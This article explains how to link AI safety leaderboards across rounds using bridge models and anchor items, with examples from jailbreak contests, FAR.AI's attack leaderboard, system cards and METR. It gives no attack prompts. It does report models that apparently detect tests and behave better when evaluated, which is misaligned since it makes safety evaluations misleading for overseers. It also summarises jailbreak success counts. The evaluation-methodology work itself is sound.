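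A new version of the leaderboard could give the same responses different scores, even if only the judges changed. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade four of the five benchmarks. Kaiyom and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, but it graded only 73% of one weak model's responses, mainly because it refused to grade harmful text.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a similar index on December 1, with 56 models and five evaluations. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The company plans later versions with more kinds of harm and more sophisticated attacks. Scores from different versions won't be comparable unless the company reruns the older models.

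Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its test items private so that it can reuse them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 17 benchmarks, which the company runs on new releases. By early December 2026, 54 models had results for chemical and biological misuse, but only 20 had results for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task). Models tested on the same benchmark can be ranked directly. Combining all 78 models on the site into one ranking would require handling missing scores, and at least one benchmark has moved to version 2.0.

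In safety testing, the model most similar to the two-way model comes from *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026). It uses the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with a safety level for each AI model and a difficulty and slope for each item. It was fitted separately to six benchmarks, each with a complete table of 29 to 82 AI models, so it doesn't link one benchmark to another. The fitted ranking nearly matched the ranking by simple score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. The method helps mainly when scores crowd near the top. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 AI models scored above 95%, yet those with 95.7% and 99.9% were nearly five units apart on the fitted scale. But 99.9% on 1,000 prompts means a single unsafe response, so the top of that scale depends on very few responses.

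### Contests with waves of attacks

In a month-long contest in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts. New target behaviors arrived in four weekly waves, so each wave was a round. All but two of the models were in the contest before its late stages, so up to 20 models linked the waves and sparse bridging was not the problem.

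The ranking divided each model's total breaks by its total chats, so it had the same problem as the raw averages in the two-round example. OpenAI's o3 joined late and came sixth, with 349 breaks in 13,958 chats, or 2.50%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper about the contest, warns that the late start may have inflated this rate. If attacks succeeded one and a half times as often late in the contest as they did overall, a comparable rate for o3 would be about 1.7%, which would put it third.

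A two-way model could estimate this correction from the number of breaks and chats for each model in each wave. Gray Swan published only the totals and gave the full attack data to the laboratories that co-sponsored the contest. Using the totals and assuming independent chats, the sampling error for o3 is 0.13 points, but this estimate is too small if the same attackers reused successful attacks.

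Comparing one contest with another is harder. Gray Swan has held 19 contests since September 2024 and tested 147 models. The 2025 contest had 22 models, one that Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 had 13, and the November 2026 contest had 24. If those sizes are typical, the average model took part in two or three contests, so there are probably many bridge models. Outsiders can't identify all of them because Gray Swan withheld the names of seven models in the 2025 results.

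The contests also differ in their targets and incentives. Prizes totaled $171,800 in spring 2025, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 for the October 2026 relaunch. The definition of a success rate can also change. The 2025 contest's overall rate was 3.4% per chat in Gray Swan's summary but 12.7% in the later paper, which defines the rate in terms of user sessions.

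### A fixed set of attacks

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on every model. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an expert chose another 500 combinations. They tested these on up to 360 harmful requests in five domains, dropping the least successful attacks at each stage. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

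| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues also tested three earlier models, including Grok 4.3. The expert-guided attacks found 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 had none, but it did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Because the attacks were the same, the two generations can be compared without estimating difficulty.

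FAR.AI plans to add models as they come out and to revise the attacks periodically. Adding a model creates no linking problem, but revising the attacks will start a new round.

### System cards as rounds

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's testing, with most major releases. Each card can be treated as a round. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of its previous version. For example, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

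The tests change from card to card. Three OpenAI documents from fall 2026 are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The table compares their section headings, from harmful requests through to obeying restrictions:

| Tests | Astra, September 3 | Sol and Luna, October 7 | Terra, October 26 |
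|---|---|---|---|
| Nine shared tests, such as challenging prompts and prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | Static and multiturn | Multiturn | Not divided by type |
| Harmful requests to agents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Declining to exploit a honeypot | Yes | No | Yes |
| MentalHealthBench | No | Yes | Yes |

A later section of the October 7 card added a test called Blocker Deception, which also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

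Nine shared headings could link the rounds strongly, since a test with the same prompts, graders and settings needs no bridge model. But a heading doesn't show whether the developer refreshed the prompts or changed the grader. If the developer did either, the comparison depends on whichever older models it retested.

Suppose each card tests only the new model and its predecessor. Comparing the oldest and newest models across three such cards means adding three gaps, each with variance 2s². If s is 3 points, as in the earlier examples, the standard error is 7.3 points, and a difference has to exceed 14.4 points to be significant. If the developer retested the oldest model beside the newest, the threshold would be 8.3 points. The chain also has no loops, so readers can't detect a faulty link from the scores.

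Between companies, even this chain is usually missing. An indicator sheet from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, lists the tests that eight companies reported for their leading models in late 2025. The companies were evaluating their own models, so only shared tests could connect them. These are few, and several exist in different forms:

| Test | Companies that reported it | Differences |
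|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Anthropic, xAI | Each with its own setup |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | Google DeepMind, xAI | xAI also used the cyber questions |
| Virology troubleshooting | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | xAI used text only |
| LAB-Bench (biology) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Different subsets; OpenAI made one open-ended |

All four measure dangerous capabilities rather than safe behavior. The sheet lists no test of scheming or misalignment that two companies' own evaluations share. It lists no tests of dangerous capabilities for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

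### How the designs compare

The institute's AI Safety Index grades companies instead of models. Many companies appear in more than one edition, so the index has many bridges, but it is meant to detect changes in those same companies. If every grade rose, an analyst couldn't tell from the grades whether the companies had improved or the graders had become more lenient.

| Ranking | Shared participants | Shared items | Changes of judge or attacker | Data for estimating errors |
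|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | All 24 models | All, within version 1.0 | None within the version | Individual responses |
| AI Security Leaderboard | All models, including three predecessors | All, until FAR.AI revises the attacks | Revisions planned | 95% intervals; full transcripts only for affected developers |
| Gray Swan's 2025 contest | Up to 20 of 22 models across waves | New behaviors each week | Attackers gained experience | Breaks and chats per model; full data only for sponsors |
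| OpenAI's system cards | Mainly predecessors | Nine headings in three documents | Headings don't identify graders | Scores per test |
| AI Safety Index | Companies that recur | Indicators, if unchanged | Graders can change | Evidence sheets by company |

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmarks, describes better record-keeping for its security benchmark. According to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, each evaluation produces records of the datasets, settings, run logs and evaluator versions. An auditor with access to those records could check whether two editions used the same test, but records alone don't supply bridge models.

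Safety benchmarks rarely report uncertainty. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. These intervals can be wide even before scores are linked across rounds. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that if half of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%.

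### When almost nothing fails

The best models on safety tests often fail less than 1% of the time, which makes them poor bridge models. At such low rates, the sampling error of a model's log-odds is roughly 1 divided by the square root of its number of failures. The error is 0.05 for o3, which had 349 failures, but 0.5 for a model with four.

Suppose a bridge model fails on 0.1% of prompts in one round and is three times as likely to fail on each prompt in the next. With 500 prompts, it still has a 22% chance of no failures in the harder round. Finding no failures in either round is therefore weak evidence about whether the difficulty changed.

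FAR.AI will face this problem when it revises its attacks. Four of the seven models it tested had no universal jailbreaks. If those four fail on a new set of attacks, the new set must be harder for them, but their old zeros can't be used to measure how much harder. Only the other three models, Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have counts above zero, and they come from two developers.

Clean results, meaning no harmful responses, are informative when failures would otherwise be common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. But 520 clean prompts are very weak evidence for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because they multiply the odds that the model has the higher rate by only 0.77.

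Mistakes by the judge also matter more when failure rates are near zero. FAR.AI's automated judge agreed with human graders on 89% of a sample of responses and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. If a leaderboard counted every flagged response, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail 2.3% of the time. Switching to a judge that wrongly flagged 1% would cut that score by more than half without any change in the model. FAR.AI's 75% threshold largely keeps false alarms out of its counts, but a ranking by average failure rate would include them.

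### Attackers learn and developers patch

Kaur points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker and the way testers choose prompts. A round effect can absorb changes in these other factors only if the changes affect all models about equally.

Human attackers improve with practice. If they get better against every model, the next round is harder, and the bridge models' scores will reflect this. But if they return with methods they perfected on the bridge models, those models will do worse than new models of equal strength. The round will then look harder than it was, and the correction will make the new models look safer than they are.

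Reusing successful attacks gives new models a similar advantage. Gray Swan built a benchmark of 4,700 attacks from its 2025 contest, choosing up to five for each combination of model and target behavior. It then tested 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. The attacks worked best on the models they were written for (their source models), and none had been written for the two newcomers. If there were 20 source models and each attack succeeded 40 percentage points more often on its own source model than on others, each source model's average failure rate would be 2 points higher than that of an equally robust newcomer.

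Developers also respond to tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without its system-level filters and found that it rarely refused requests in one benchmark. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its first findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. Variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. A score for "GPT-6.2 Astra" therefore means little unless the tester identifies the variant.

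In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI describes a similar response, crediting its tests with leading to fixes by OpenAI and Google. Such fixes are good for safety, but patching a bridge model without changing its name makes newcomers look less safe than they are. If a patch stops only the tested attacks, the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

Models can also detect that they are being tested. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better whenever it detects a test will look too safe in every round, and adding bridge models can't correct that. If it detects the tests more easily in some rounds than in others, its scores will also contain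 a model-by-round interaction. Older bridge models that never detect the tests would not reveal that difference between rounds.

Technical settings can have a large effect on an attack's success rate even when the model and the attack stay the same. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable setups, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message, the rate was 47%.

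### How large a gap has to be

To judge whether a gap could survive a change of round, an analyst needs an estimate of s, the typical error in a safety score. Kaiyom and colleagues supply data for a rough one. They ran nine models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, both in plain form and with an automated attack. Treating the two forms as rounds gives nine bridge models, and the scores can be read as percentages of safe responses:

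| Model | Plain | Attacked | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.1 | 87.9 | 10.2 | 1.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.3 | 62.5 | 28.8 | 1.84 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8 | 60.2 | 29.6 | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9 | 76.5 | 8.4 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 62.2 | 20.7 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.7 | 63.0 | 9.7 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.0 | 48.3 | 15.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 1.48 |
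| Mixtral 8x7B | 45.1 | 31.4 | 13.7 | 0.58 |

The attacked round would look 8 points harder if GPT-4o mini were the only bridge and 35 points harder if GPT-3.5 Turbo were, so every newcomer's corrected score would be 27 points higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The drops still differ after conversion to log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.62, which makes s about 0.44. If both rounds used all 321 requests, sampling error explains only about a seventh of the variance in the drops, and most of the rest would be interaction.

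The variance formula turns s into the smallest significant gap. Because s comes from nine models, the multiplier is 2.31 instead of 1.96. The result is a ratio between two models' odds of failing:

| Comparison | Smallest significant ratio | Failure rate that is clearly worse than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Same round | 4.2 | 4.0% |
| Two rounds, four bridge models | 4.9 | 4.7% |
| Two rounds, one bridge model | 7.5 | 7.1% |
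| Four rounds, one bridge model per join | 17 | 15% |

The same-round threshold applies when comparing how safe models are against attacks beyond those tested. If only the attacks in that round are of interest, sampling error is the only error that matters, so smaller gaps can be meaningful. The thresholds are rough because adding an attack probably changes a test more than a new edition usually would. They also don't account for biases from sources such as patched bridge models.

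In Gray Swan's contests, the most robust model had a break rate of 1.47% in spring 2025 and 0.3% in November 2026, a ratio of about 5. Even if one bridge model linked the two contests directly and both defined attempts in the same way, the ratio would have to exceed 7.5 to show a real improvement. Luck is also more likely to have helped because each rate belongs to a contest's winner.

Luck and interactions can also widen the gaps between models within a contest. If 22 equally robust models had errors of this size, the worst model's odds of failing would typically be about 5 times the best model's. The actual ratio in 2025 was 4.7. Averaging over the contest's 44 scenarios should have removed some of the interaction, so the real errors were probably smaller than s suggests, but the ranking of neighboring models is still weak evidence of how they would rank against other attacks.

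### Gaps that survive

Some gaps are so large that no plausible linking error could reverse them. In the November 2026 contest, break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an odds ratio of about 43. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks produced universal jailbreaks 77% of the time against Grok 4.5 and never against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the true rate for those two were 0.6%, about the highest rate consistent with no successes in 500 attempts, the odds ratio would be over 500. FAR.AI's estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search ranged from $58 to more than $14,000.

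Both gaps come from tests that compared the models directly, so they would still be convincing if the rounds were only sparsely linked. They can't show how the models would do against a different kind of attack.

Repeated direct comparisons can support a claim even without any link between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in HELM Safety, Claude models took the first three places in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, and Claude Fable 5 was one of two current models without a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. Because these results came from different tests and judges, they are good evidence that Anthropic's safeguards compared well with its rivals' at the time. But no test included both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, so the results can't be used to measure how much safer Claude Fable 5 is.

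FAR.AI's results also suggest that some changes of attack may be easy to correct for. Switching from random to expert-guided attacks raised the log-odds of success by 3.91 for Grok 4.5 and 3.85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In percentage points, the increases were 71 and 44, so the additive model fits far better in log-odds. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but both sets of attacks used the same building blocks, which may explain why the log-odds increases were so similar. HarmBench's plain and attacked requests had much less in common, and the change in success between them varied widely across the nine bridge models.

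## Designing rounds that can be linked

Leaderboard operators decide which models and items to carry into the next round, so they can plan the link before testing starts. The number of bridge models they need depends on what the link has to estimate. Four or five are usually enough to estimate how much harder the new round is, but it can take thirty to tell whether the round also widens the differences between models.

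### A new version of METR's task suite

In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes half of the time, with version 1.1. As METR (2026) explains in its announcement, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which left 102 of the 228 tasks unchanged. It reran only 14 of the 33 earlier models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. For seven models, the announcement lists both estimates side by side, in minutes:

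| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line to seven such pairs on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so the new version seems to stretch the differences between models as well as shifting them. If one model's old horizon was ten times another's, its new one would be about sixteen times as long. (Costa used data from August. The January figures in the table give a slope of 1.26.)

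This diagnostic comes from one author and covers seven models. Costa calculates that a link of seven models has an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if the slope differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models with the same noise and spread. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact, and errors in them would tend to make the slope too low.

The result depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. The slope for the other five models in the table is 1.03. Costa refitted the line without each model in turn and got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, but each fit still included at least one version of GPT-4. GPT-4o, which is not in the table, also fell, from 9.2 minutes to 5, so the drop isn't limited to those two versions. But a straight-line fit can't separate a steady stretch from a drop that affects only models with short horizons.

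Short time horizons may be hard to estimate reliably. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can change its time horizon substantially.

On average, the five newer models have horizons 23% longer under version 1.1 than under the old version, while the two GPT-4 versions have horizons about half as long. The choice of bridge models would therefore decide whether the new suite looks easier or harder. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days under the old version to 131 days under the new one, although the two trends cover slightly different sets of models.

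METR also changed its testing software, but it checked that change separately by running three models on the new tasks under both systems. The two systems gave almost identical horizons, at 116 and 119 minutes for o3. An operator who changes the items, software and judge at once can't tell which change affected the scores.

Costa's second example shows that the choice of scale also affects the link. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor. For six models with scores on both, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds (95% interval 0.79 to 1.16), 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in the logarithm of the score. The relationship therefore looks like a simple shift in log-odds but a large stretch in the logarithm of the score, so an operator should choose the scale before calculating the link. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, answer options and reasoning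 demands, and Costa treats the comparison as a stress test of linking methods rather than a true link.

### Shared items and shared test-takers

The two basic designs for linking educational tests use either common test-takers, who play the same role as bridge models, or common items, called anchors. School tests usually rely on anchors because students learn between sittings and few of them take both tests.

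A downloaded AI model doesn't learn from taking a test, which makes it a better common test-taker than a student. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split benchmarks into blocks of at least 100 items, fitted each block separately and used the models to align the blocks. They had more than 3,000 models, all of which had answered every item. Few leaderboards have anywhere near that many models, but most have plenty of items.

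Anchors have the advantage that every model in both rounds contributes to the link. Suppose that two rounds test 20 different models each and share a quarter of their items. As in the earlier illustration, a full score has an error variance of 9 squared points, 5 from sampling and 4 from the model-by-round interaction. On a quarter of the items, the sampling part is four times as large, so the variance is 24. The gap between the two groups' average scores on the shared items then has a variance of:

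2 × 24/20 = 2.4

With the anchor items, the standard error of the gap is 1.5 points. With b bridge models and no shared items, the variance of the same gap would be 18/20 + 18/b, so it would take twelve bridge models to match that precision. The calculation assumes that the anchors are equally hard for both groups. If they have leaked into the newer models' training data, those models will all look too strong, and adding more models won't correct the error.

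Rounds that share anchors can be fitted in two ways. Joint fitting estimates all the rounds together, which uses all the data but changes old models' published scores whenever a new round is added. Fixed-anchor fitting keeps the anchors' difficulties at their earlier estimates and estimates only what is new. Old scores stay the same, but any error in those difficulties carries over into every later round.

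In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) put 782 models on one scale by using whole benchmarks as fixed anchors. Zhu set the rule for selecting anchors before fitting. A benchmark needed at least ten scores on each side of July 1, 2024, and had to separate the newer models clearly. Ten of the 64 benchmarks qualified.

Zhu then tested whether the anchors worked differently for models from different years. Six of the nine anchors that the test could examine did, which is consistent with leaked questions, although models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing those six hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998). But Zhu wanted the scale to measure how fast AI prices fall at a given level of capability, and under one treatment of measurement error, removing the anchors changed the estimated fall from 59% a year to 32%. Under Zhu's preregistered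 treatment, the change was smaller and could have been chance. Faulty anchors can therefore distort the distances between models, and any rate of progress calculated from them, while hardly affecting the ranking.

### Finding anchors that have drifted

A single anchor item is as risky as a single bridge model. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students on a 13-item exam. With item 1 as the anchor, almost every other item seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. Using item 10 instead shifted all the estimated differences by the same amount, so a different set of items seemed to differ. It was impossible to tell from the students' answers alone which anchor was right.

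According to the review *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a short list of anchors is easier to vet but gives less precision, and adding unsound anchors distorts the scale. The anchors should also resemble the rest of the test. In *Exploring the Accuracy of MIRT Scale Linking Procedures for Mixed-format Tests* (2018), links were more accurate when the anchors included written-answer questions as well as multiple-choice ones. A safety round that contains both single prompts and long agent tasks should therefore have anchors of both kinds.

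Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, built these checks into the Duolingo English Test, which has tens of thousands of items in each quarter. They fitted each quarter separately and then looked for the stretch A and the shift B that put its abilities on the scale of a reference quarter:

ability on the reference scale = A × ability + B

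The two-way fixed-effects model is the special case in which A equals 1. To find A and B, they fitted a provisional link and removed the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, repeating this up to five times. They then fitted the final link with a method that limits the influence of remaining outliers. Individual anchors could therefore drift as long as the set as a whole did not.

They also repeated the final link for 200 random draws from the range of plausible item difficulties. A and B differ between draws, so every result's uncertainty includes the uncertainty in the link. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all four quarters, and the estimated uncertainties correlated at 0.97.

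Three bridge models are too few to discard the worst tenth. Having so few models also makes it difficult to check individual items for drift. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) examines student records in which the typical item had 48 answers spread over ten periods. A test could detect drift in such an item only if its success rate jumped from about 50% to 92% in one period. An item that five or ten models answer once per round would be no easier to check. An operator can still compare groups of anchors, such as public items against secret ones.

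METR's horizons depend on an external measure, the time people need for each task, much as ForecastBench depends on market prices. In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in human times when calculating the results. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

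### What to do with twelve spare test runs

A test run here means putting one model through one round's items, which takes a substantial amount of work. According to a technical note by METR (2026), METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. That is roughly 1,800 attempts per model.

Suppose that round 1 tested twenty models and that round 2 will test eleven new ones and one bridge model. The operator can afford twelve more runs. With the same error variances as before, the options compare as follows:

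| Use of the twelve runs | Bridge models | Standard error of the round difference | Standard error, old model against newcomer | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test twelve more new models | 1 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| Double the items in round 2 | 1 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 10.9 |
| Retest four old models, test eight new ones | 5 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Retest twelve old models | 13 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 8.6 |

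The last two columns apply to models that took part in only one round. Adding twelve new models does not improve the link, and doubling the items reduces only the sampling error in round 2.

The first four retests cut the error in the round difference by more than half, and the next eight cut it by only another 0.7 points. The mixed plan is the best of these for a general leaderboard because it also ranks eight more new models. An operator who mainly wants to know whether this year's models are safer than last year's should retest all twelve, since the round difference affects every newcomer in that comparison.

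Which models the operator retests matters as much as how many. To detect a stretch, the bridge models have to differ in ability. If x is a bridge model's score in round 1 and x̄ is the average of those scores, the standard error of the slope is roughly:

√2 × s / √(sum of (x − x̄)²)

With s = 3, five bridge models spaced evenly over 30 points give a standard error of 0.18. Five within 6 points of one another give 0.89, and even thirteen within that range give 0.63. Costa also points out that a wider spread can greatly reduce the number of models needed. By the same arithmetic, doubling the spread of the METR bridge models would lower the number needed to detect a 10% stretch from 31 to about ten. No bridge model should score near 0% or 100%.

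### A procedure and its costs

The operator should write down the rule for choosing bridge models before seeing any scores from the rounds it wants to link. The rule can use results on an unrelated benchmark to identify weak, average and strong models. Choosing the top, middle and bottom scorers from round 1 is less safe, because top scorers tend to have been lucky and bottom scorers unlucky. Their luck will roughly cancel in the estimated shift between rounds, but both groups will tend to score closer to the middle in round 2, so the new round will appear to compress differences between models. Some bridge models chosen early will turn out to score near 0% or 100%, so the rule should name one or two reserves.

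Most of the bridge models should be open-weight (anyone can download them), and the operator should store the exact files, settings and software. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) use a fixed panel of nine reference models in this way for tests that include refusal of harmful requests. They estimate each item's difficulty from the panel's answers and keep that estimate fixed when they test new models. When they need harder items, they run those on the same panel.

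Storing and running old models requires hardware, and a frozen panel also becomes obsolete. Wang and colleagues keep an item only if at least one panel model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. Once new models are far ahead of the panel, every panel model will fail the items that are hard for the new ones, and the panel can no longer be used to measure how hard those items are. The operator therefore has to add a stronger model every round or two, while the older members can still be compared with it.

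Proprietary models can cover the top of the range, but the operator has to retest them before their developers withdraw them. METR did this for two models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, by running the new tasks on its old software. Some important records also lack open-weight bridge models. None of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's audit had a METR time horizon.

Some shared items should stay secret. For *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) released 615 of their 820 reasoning problems and kept 205 private. They plan to investigate any model that scores significantly differently on the two sets. The typical difference was 0.13 log-odds before the release, when no model could have trained on either set, so a small difference is not evidence of a leak. Each problem took about 11 hours of expert work, so the private set took roughly 2,250 hours.

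Test items don't stay secret, because every test of a proprietary model sends them to its developer's servers. Patel and colleagues rely on agreements that the developer will not train on them. In safety testing, keeping attacks secret also prevents developers from fixing the weaknesses those attacks expose. A reasonable compromise is to disclose serious attacks and remove them from the anchors at the same time, keeping enough unused attacks in reserve to replace them.

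Anchors can also become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. The next update, in November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An operator should include some anchors that almost no current model can solve, even though they will add little to this year's ranking, because they may be the only ones that still separate models next year.

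Every join between rounds needs at least two bridge models, so that the rounds stay connected if either one is removed. The leave-out corrections for variances have the same requirement. The two models should come from different developers, because versions of one model can share errors, as the two versions of GPT-4 may have done. Four or five bridge models are better, for the reasons in the budget example. Each one needs a full run in every round, which may mean testing one fewer new model. METR already measures some releases late or skips them because its capacity is limited, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

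The operator should publish an overlap table with the scores, listing which version of each model took which items and under what settings. This takes almost no effort, but some developers want their models kept anonymous. Patel and colleagues withheld six of their 53 tested configurations for confidentiality. A code name that stays the same from round to round would protect the developer and still let outsiders see the link. Secret items can have permanent code numbers for the same purpose.

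Finally, the operator should refit the ranking leaving out one bridge model at a time, then all of one developer's bridge models at a time, and publish how far every other model moves. When Patel and colleagues removed each configuration in turn and scored it against the refitted items, no score moved by more than 0.063 log-odds. Their table is nearly complete, which makes the link strong, so a leaderboard with only three bridge models may not be as stable.

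The refits take little computing time and may show that the main comparison depends on one bridge model. If removing that model changes which generation of models looks safer, the operator should publish the rounds as separate rankings until it has tested more bridge models.
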